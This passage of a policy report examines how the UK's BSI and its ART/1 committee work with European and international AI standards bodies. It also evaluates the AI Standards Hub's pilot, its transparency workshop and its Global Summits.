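The duty affects BSI before a European standard is finished. Once CEN and CENELEC adopt a project, a rule called standstill stops members from publishing national standards that could undermine it. Members may still publish unaltered ISO and IEC standards if no European standard exists yet, so BSI can give British users an international text straight away and renumber it later.

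### How ART/1 works at both levels

ART/1 covers both committees, so it can decide what the UK wants from an international text and whether it wants Europe to adopt that text. Its work depends on which of three options JTC 21 takes.

JTC 21 can adopt an SC 42 text unchanged. CEN and CENELEC have agreements with ISO and IEC that allow a draft to be approved at the international and European levels in parallel, which saves ART/1 from considering the same document twice. In June 2026, for example, BSI issued a draft of ISO/IEC 42102, on describing the methods and capabilities of AI systems, that was already labelled BS EN ISO/IEC. British experts who want to change such a text should concentrate on SC 42.

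JTC 21 can also adopt an SC 42 text with changes, which CEN and CENELEC call "common modifications". BSI would then have to publish the European version and, if its edition of the original conflicted with that version, withdraw it. ART/1 could therefore get the wording it wanted in SC 42 and then lose it from the British Standard, although the original would remain available from ISO. None of the standards in the table above had this problem.

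Finally, JTC 21 can write its own text, as it did with EN 18286. BSI explained in its webinar slides that neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, matched the obligations in Article 17 of the AI Act. For example, neither covered a strategy for complying with the regulation. A company that already uses ISO/IEC 42001 can build on it, and BSI's edition of EN 18286 includes a mapping to help, but ISO/IEC 42001 does not by itself give the company the presumption of conformity.

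Risk management may be the next case. JTC 21 is drafting its own standard, prEN 18228, even though it has already adopted ISO/IEC 23894. ISO/IEC 23894 treats risk management as a way for an organisation to protect value and achieve its objectives, while the AI Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Both standards could remain in use, since European standards are not supposed to conflict. ART/1 is responsible for the UK draft of prEN 18228 and needs people who understand both EU law and AI.

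### Is it worth taking part?

Access to the EU market, the usual argument for membership, is a good reason for British exporters to use EN 18286 but a weaker reason for BSI to be a member of CEN and CENELEC. BSI's sales page for the British edition, *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), claims that using the standard can "support reliable access to applicable EU markets". An American company can also buy EN 18286, follow it and benefit from the presumption of conformity, although the US has no seat in CEN or CENELEC.

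Membership gives the UK a say in the text. British exporters will have to meet the AI Act whatever BSI does, so they benefit if British experts can remove an unworkable requirement while the standard is still a draft. The limits on BSI's vote matter less during drafting, because working groups work by discussion and JTC 21 seeks consensus before a ballot. As in SC 42, it is hard to know how much British experts have achieved this way. Companies also benefit from having the same standard in 34 countries. The UK's own system of designated standards, which supports its product regulations, also refers to European standards.

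The main objection is that BSI has to publish standards that serve the EU AI Act, a law on which the UK had no vote. BSI also has no decisive vote on the Commission's requests or the resulting standards. It publishes a British Standard whose title refers to "EU AI Act regulatory purposes", and it cannot publish a British Standard that contradicts EN 18286 or adds requirements within its scope.

BSI's duty to adopt European standards is not much of a burden yet. British Standards are voluntary, so a company that sells only in the UK can ignore BS EN 18286. The duty applies to BSI and does not stop Parliament from passing a different law. CEN and CENELEC also have a procedure for recording differences that national regulations require. Because EN 18286 is specifically about the EU's AI Act, BSI could probably publish a quality management standard for a future British law without creating a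 conflict.

A European standard with a broader scope, such as one on testing or risk management, could be more of a problem if the UK wanted its own approach. Very different British rules might even put BSI's membership in doubt, since yellow-type membership depends on an agreement with the EU on regulatory convergence. At present, the case for taking part is stronger, because the UK has no general AI law for European standards to conflict with and its exporters already have to prepare for the AI Act.

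## How the Hub brings in new experts, and what is known of its effect

ART/1 needs members who understand AI and have time to read drafts, and part of the AI Standards Hub's job is to find them. During its pilot, from October 2022 to March 2023, the Hub attracted hundreds of users. Few of them answered a survey, but most of those who did liked the Hub. There is no public count of how many users later joined ART/1, and no clear case of a standard that changed because of the Hub.

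### The reasoning behind the Hub

The Hub's plan has four steps. People who work with AI learn which standards matter to them, some of them contribute to drafts, this wider group improves the UK's input, and the UK gains influence abroad. Taylor, Caeiro and Pagnacco (2023), in *AI Standards Hub Evaluation 2023*, assessed the pilot against a fuller version of this plan in the review that DSIT commissioned from Oxford Information Labs. Their figures cover the early steps much better than the later ones:

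| Step | The Hub's main tools | What the pilot recorded |
|---|---|---|
| People learn which standards matter | Standards database, online training | 346 standards listed, over 6,000 searches, 7 training modules |
| Some people contribute | Links to BSI's open drafts, workshops, regulators' forum | 793 clicks to BSI's drafts, 71 people in the regulators' forum |
| A wider group improves the UK's input | Encouragement to comment to ART/1 or join it | No figure |
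| The UK gains influence | Events and contacts with foreign governments and standards bodies | Opinions of about 25 users |

Users of the database can filter standards by stage of development and get a notice when a standard's status changes. If BSI has opened a draft to public comment, they can click through to it on BSI's website. During the pilot, the Hub sent notices of ten status changes and recommended that users comment on four open drafts. Commenting is the most direct way for Hub users to influence the UK position, because ART/1 has to consider public comments even from people its members don't know. BSI also used some of the pilot's events to encourage new people to comment.

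One interviewee thought the Hub's training helped people do more than "just turning up and casting a vote". The forum for regulators began after regulators told the Hub they had too little time to influence standards and did not understand them well enough. It met three times during the pilot, and participation rose from 21 people to 71, drawn from 25 regulatory bodies.

The third step is the most debatable. Extra readers would help with ART/1's heavy workload, and consumer groups and small companies may notice problems that large developers miss. But the UK abstains when ART/1's members cannot agree, so a more varied committee might produce both better comments and more abstentions. Whether that counts as more influence depends on what the UK wants, since abstaining is better than voting for a bad standard but does little to help a good one.

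### The workshop on transparency and explainability

The best-documented attempt to involve new people in a draft was a five-hour workshop that the Hub held at the Alan Turing Institute on 11 January 2023. It covered early SC 42 drafts of ISO/IEC 12792, on what information to disclose about AI systems, and ISO/IEC TS 6254, on explaining how they behave. According to the Hub's *Towards transparent and explainable AI*, the event was free and open to people from any background, with no experience of standards required. Participants received reading in advance, and those who had attended an earlier webinar had priority for places.

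Adam Leon Smith and Lauriane Aufrant, a researcher at the French institute Inria, led the discussion. Both were helping to write the drafts in SC 42's Working Group 3. Participants started from the existing draft definitions and suggested changes. Their proposals, in the AI Standards Hub's *Output from workshop on ISO/IEC standards for AI transparency and explainability*, were as follows:

- Transparency is the availability to stakeholders of "meaningful, faithful, comprehensive, accessible and understandable information" about relevant aspects of an AI system.
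- Interpretability is how easily a stakeholder can understand, in good time, what a system is for, why it behaves as it does, whether it is working as it should, and how different inputs could change the outcome.
- Explainability, in policy, is the ability to give stakeholders concise and useful explanatory information beyond the system's results. This could include documents about how developers built the system, or basic training for non-specialists.
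- Explainability, for algorithms, is a system's ability to produce correct reasons for its own behaviour, in time for people to check whether it is working as it should.

The Hub invited comments online until 1 February. The workshop had preferred "faithful" to "truthful", but one participant now questioned this choice, arguing that "truthful" sets a higher bar because it requires someone to make the facts apparent as well as represent them honestly. For example, a developer's accurate report of a badly designed test would be faithful to the results but could still mislead people about the system. Smith changed the word to "truthful" for the time being and added a note about the debate.

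Another commenter wanted a clearer distinction between interpretability and explainability. The commenter considered a model interpretable only if experts in the subject can fairly easily predict its output from a given input. Smith promised to raise this with the working group, but expected its experts to reply that the claim does not always hold.

### How the published definitions compare

The Hub planned to send a final version to Working Group 3, and it now reports on its page for the event that the facilitators shared the results. ISO and IEC published TS 6254 in September 2025 and ISO/IEC 12792 two months later.

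The workshop's definition of transparency does not appear in ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025) or in TS 6254. The taxonomy uses the definition from ISO/IEC 22989, SC 42's 2022 standard on AI terms: appropriate information about the system is made available to relevant stakeholders. TS 6254 has nearly the same definition, with "communicated" in place of "made available". Neither definition requires the information to be faithful or truthful. TS 6254 even allows an explanation for an end user to put ease of understanding ahead of faithfulness to the system's inner workings.

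The definition of explainability is closer to the workshop's proposals. ISO/IEC (2025) defined it in TS 6254 as a property that enables "a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". Oddly, this is most like the workshop's definition of interpretability, which also concerns people understanding why a system behaves as it does. Under both definitions, the methods can include analysis and visualisation as well as explanations from the system itself.

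The workshop separated interpretability from two kinds of explainability, while TS 6254 uses "explainability" as an umbrella term and does not distinguish it from interpretability. TS 6254 does define "intrinsic interpretability", for models whose structure or content makes their decision process understandable. It also excludes AI literacy from explainability, whereas the workshop's policy definition could include training for non-specialists.

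The similarities are weak evidence that the workshop influenced the text. Participants were editing the working group's own draft, so any shared wording may predate the workshop. The group then worked on TS 6254 for more than two years and dealt with comments from many countries. To show influence, a researcher would need the pre-workshop draft and a record of what the group did with the Hub's proposals.

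The proposals also lacked the status of a formal UK comment, so the working group did not have to respond to them and they did not bind the UK. Smith and Aufrant could raise them as experts in the working group, and Smith told one commenter that some of the workshop's points would go back to the group "informally". This route is quick and reaches the drafters while they are still choosing the wording. It also suits an early draft, because countries do not send formal comments until later.

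The working group would have had to deal with a formal UK comment, but participants would first have had to persuade ART/1 to make one. A participant who cared about the word "truthful" would have been wise to try both routes.

### What the 2023 evaluation measured

DSIT gave the pilot about £1.3 million, and the three partners contributed in kind. By April 2023 the Hub had 869 user accounts, and at about the same time its newsletter had 1,030 subscribers. The Turing counted 801 live attendees across 13 events. That figure presumably leaves out the launch, which had an audience of 1,024, all but 108 of them online.

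Taylor and colleagues judged the pilot "widely successful". This is fair for the setting up of the Hub, since in six months the partners built a working database, ran a full programme of events and attracted regulators. The evidence that the Hub increased the UK's influence is much weaker.

Much of it comes from a survey with 29 replies, equal to 3.34% of the user accounts, and 16 interviews. The mix of organisations among the respondents was similar to the mix among users, which is reassuring. But people who had lost interest in the Hub were less likely to reply, as the evaluators acknowledge. DSIT also ran the survey and the interviews itself, although it had paid for the pilot. Some people may have been reluctant to criticise the Hub to its funder. The main results were:

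| Question | Answers | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the Hub's resources meet your expectations? | 28 | 61% | 25% | 14% |
| Is the Hub helping the UK AI community to influence and engage in standards? | 25 | 68% | 20% | 12% |
| Is it helping the community to have a recognised international voice in standards? (first result) | 24 | 67% | 17% | 17% |
| The same statement (second result) | 25 | 56% | 24% | 20% |

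Respondents gave scores from 1 to 10. The evaluators counted 6 to 10 as positive, 5 as neutral and 1 to 4 as negative, so a 6 counted the same as a 10. With so few answers, one person could change a result by about four percentage points.

The evaluation also reports that 82.4% of respondents considered the Hub a good place to collaborate and share knowledge. It does not give the number of answers, but 14 out of 17 is the only result that matches this percentage with 29 or fewer respondents, so about 12 people seem to have skipped the question.

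The last two rows of the table appear to reflect a mistake in the evaluation, which gives two different results for the same statement about the UK's voice in the development of standards. The questionnaire in its appendix has three similar statements, about the UK's voice in standards development, market behaviour and policy decisions, so one of the results probably belongs to market behaviour or policy. The evaluators use 67% in their summary, but the correct figure for standards could be 56%.

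Either way, the result reflects the opinions of 14 or 16 people. That is weak evidence for the government's claim, reported in MLex's *UK's AI Standards Hub shown to be having global influence, government says*, that the Hub had helped give the UK an internationally recognised voice. Users also knew less about the Hub's international work than the partners did, so they were not well placed to judge it.

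The evaluation does not report how many people joined ART/1 after using the Hub or how many sent comments on a draft, which would be the most useful figures. The 793 clicks to BSI's drafts show some interest, but one person could have clicked many times, and a visitor could have read a draft without commenting. Jones and Tan described ART/1's membership as growing in 2023, but it might have grown without the Hub, since interest in AI was rising quickly at the time.

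The partners told the evaluators that they wanted to measure results such as a percentage increase in UK participation, and the evaluators recommended a small set of indicators with targets. BSI already surveys applicants to its committees, so it could easily add a question asking those applying to ART/1 whether they had used the Hub.

### Why newcomers stay away

Interviewees described the standards world as "impenetrable" to outsiders. One interviewee from civil society complained that standards organisations give newcomers no introduction, just "very boring documents" that few people have the skills to understand. Others found the field disorganised or "excessively political". Start-ups often lack the resources to follow standards, and people in most of the sectors that AI standards affect never come across them in their normal work.

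Few civil society groups took part in the Hub's work, interest was concentrated around London, and discussions at events rarely turned into joint work. Some users did not know whether the Hub wanted them to spend time on international committees or leave that to others.

The partners and users suggested several remedies:

- training designed for civil society groups;
- events in more cities, with money for travel;
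- funding for projects proposed by the Hub's users;
- a certificate in AI standards skills;
- a fellowship for people taking part in standards development.

Taylor and colleagues added that DSIT could connect the Hub with the UK's delegations to standards bodies.

Training addresses a lack of knowledge, which is only part of the problem. ART/1's members are unpaid, and a working group can hold dozens of calls in six months. A charity or a ten-person company could understand the process and still be unable to spare anyone. A fellowship looks like the most promising remedy, provided it pays for people's time. The AI Standards Hub mentions neither a fellowship nor travel money in its description of its work.

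### Funding and staff since the pilot

DSIT and the partners disagreed about who should pay for the Hub after the pilot. DSIT wanted the partners to take full ownership and find a wider range of funders, while the partners hoped DSIT would keep contributing. The evaluators advised them to spend six months planning for the following two or three years. They also suggested that DSIT either prepare an orderly exit or become a formal partner and pay part of the cost. The Hub still names DSIT as a supporter but does not say how much money DSIT provides, so it is hard to judge whether the Hub could afford something like a fellowship.

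Florian Ostmann, who led the Hub's work at the Turing, has moved to the London School of Economics. UKAS now seems to be a full partner in the Hub, which listed it among the "partner organisations" in its 2026 summit programme.

The Turing also works on AI governance for BridgeAI, a government-funded programme that helps businesses adopt AI. Arcangelo Leone De Castris, who manages this work, also supports the Hub. BridgeAI might reach small companies that would never look at a standards database. But a company can learn to follow a standard without intending to help write one, and there is no public sign that BridgeAI has brought new members to ART/1.

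### The Global Summits

The Hub's most visible recent work has been two international conferences. The first Global Summit took place in London and online on 17 and 18 March 2025, according to the AI Standards Hub. The Hub organised it with the OECD, the UN human rights office and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition. Speakers included senior figures from ISO, IEC and the European Commission, and representatives of civil society groups such as ARTICLE 19.

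Ollie Ilott, the director of the AI Security Institute, was also on the programme for a panel on governing foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind many AI products. The organisers wanted closer cooperation between AI safety researchers and standards bodies. This was a useful contact because the Institute appears to do little in SC 42, but speaking at a conference is much less work than joining a drafting group.

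The second summit took place in Glasgow on 16 and 17 March 2026. In-person attendance was by invitation, but anyone could watch the sessions online. One panel discussed how to carry out the Seoul Statement, a commitment to inclusive and human-centred AI standards adopted at the International AI Standards Summit in Seoul in December 2025. David Cuckow of BSI spoke alongside officials from ISO, IEC and ETSI. The Hub's programme does not mention any role for the Hub at the Seoul summit.

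Events like these can help the UK indirectly, because British officials and experts meet the people who run other countries' committees and may later find it easier to get support for a proposal. But a summit does not add a British expert to a working group. The January 2023 workshop, with its advance reading and two experts from the working group, was much closer to that goal. The Hub still does this kind of work. In mid-2026 the most recent entries on its *Events* page were the Glasgow summit, a DSIT summit held straight after it, and a consultation session on ETSI's draft standard for securing AI.

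The Hub's stated aims have also become more international. In 2022 the UK government wanted it to increase the UK's contribution to global AI standards. The Turing described the Hub for the 2025 AI Action Summit in the Paris Peace Forum's *AI Standards Hub* (2025). That description emphasises civil society, human rights expertise and "perspectives from all parts of the world", and does not mention British influence.

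The two aims can support each other, since a country that helps others take part may earn goodwill, but they can also conflict. A session on wider participation at the 2025 summit included speakers from Kenya's standards body and Brazil's software industry. If more experts from such countries join SC 42, its standards may well improve, but British experts will have more people to persuade.
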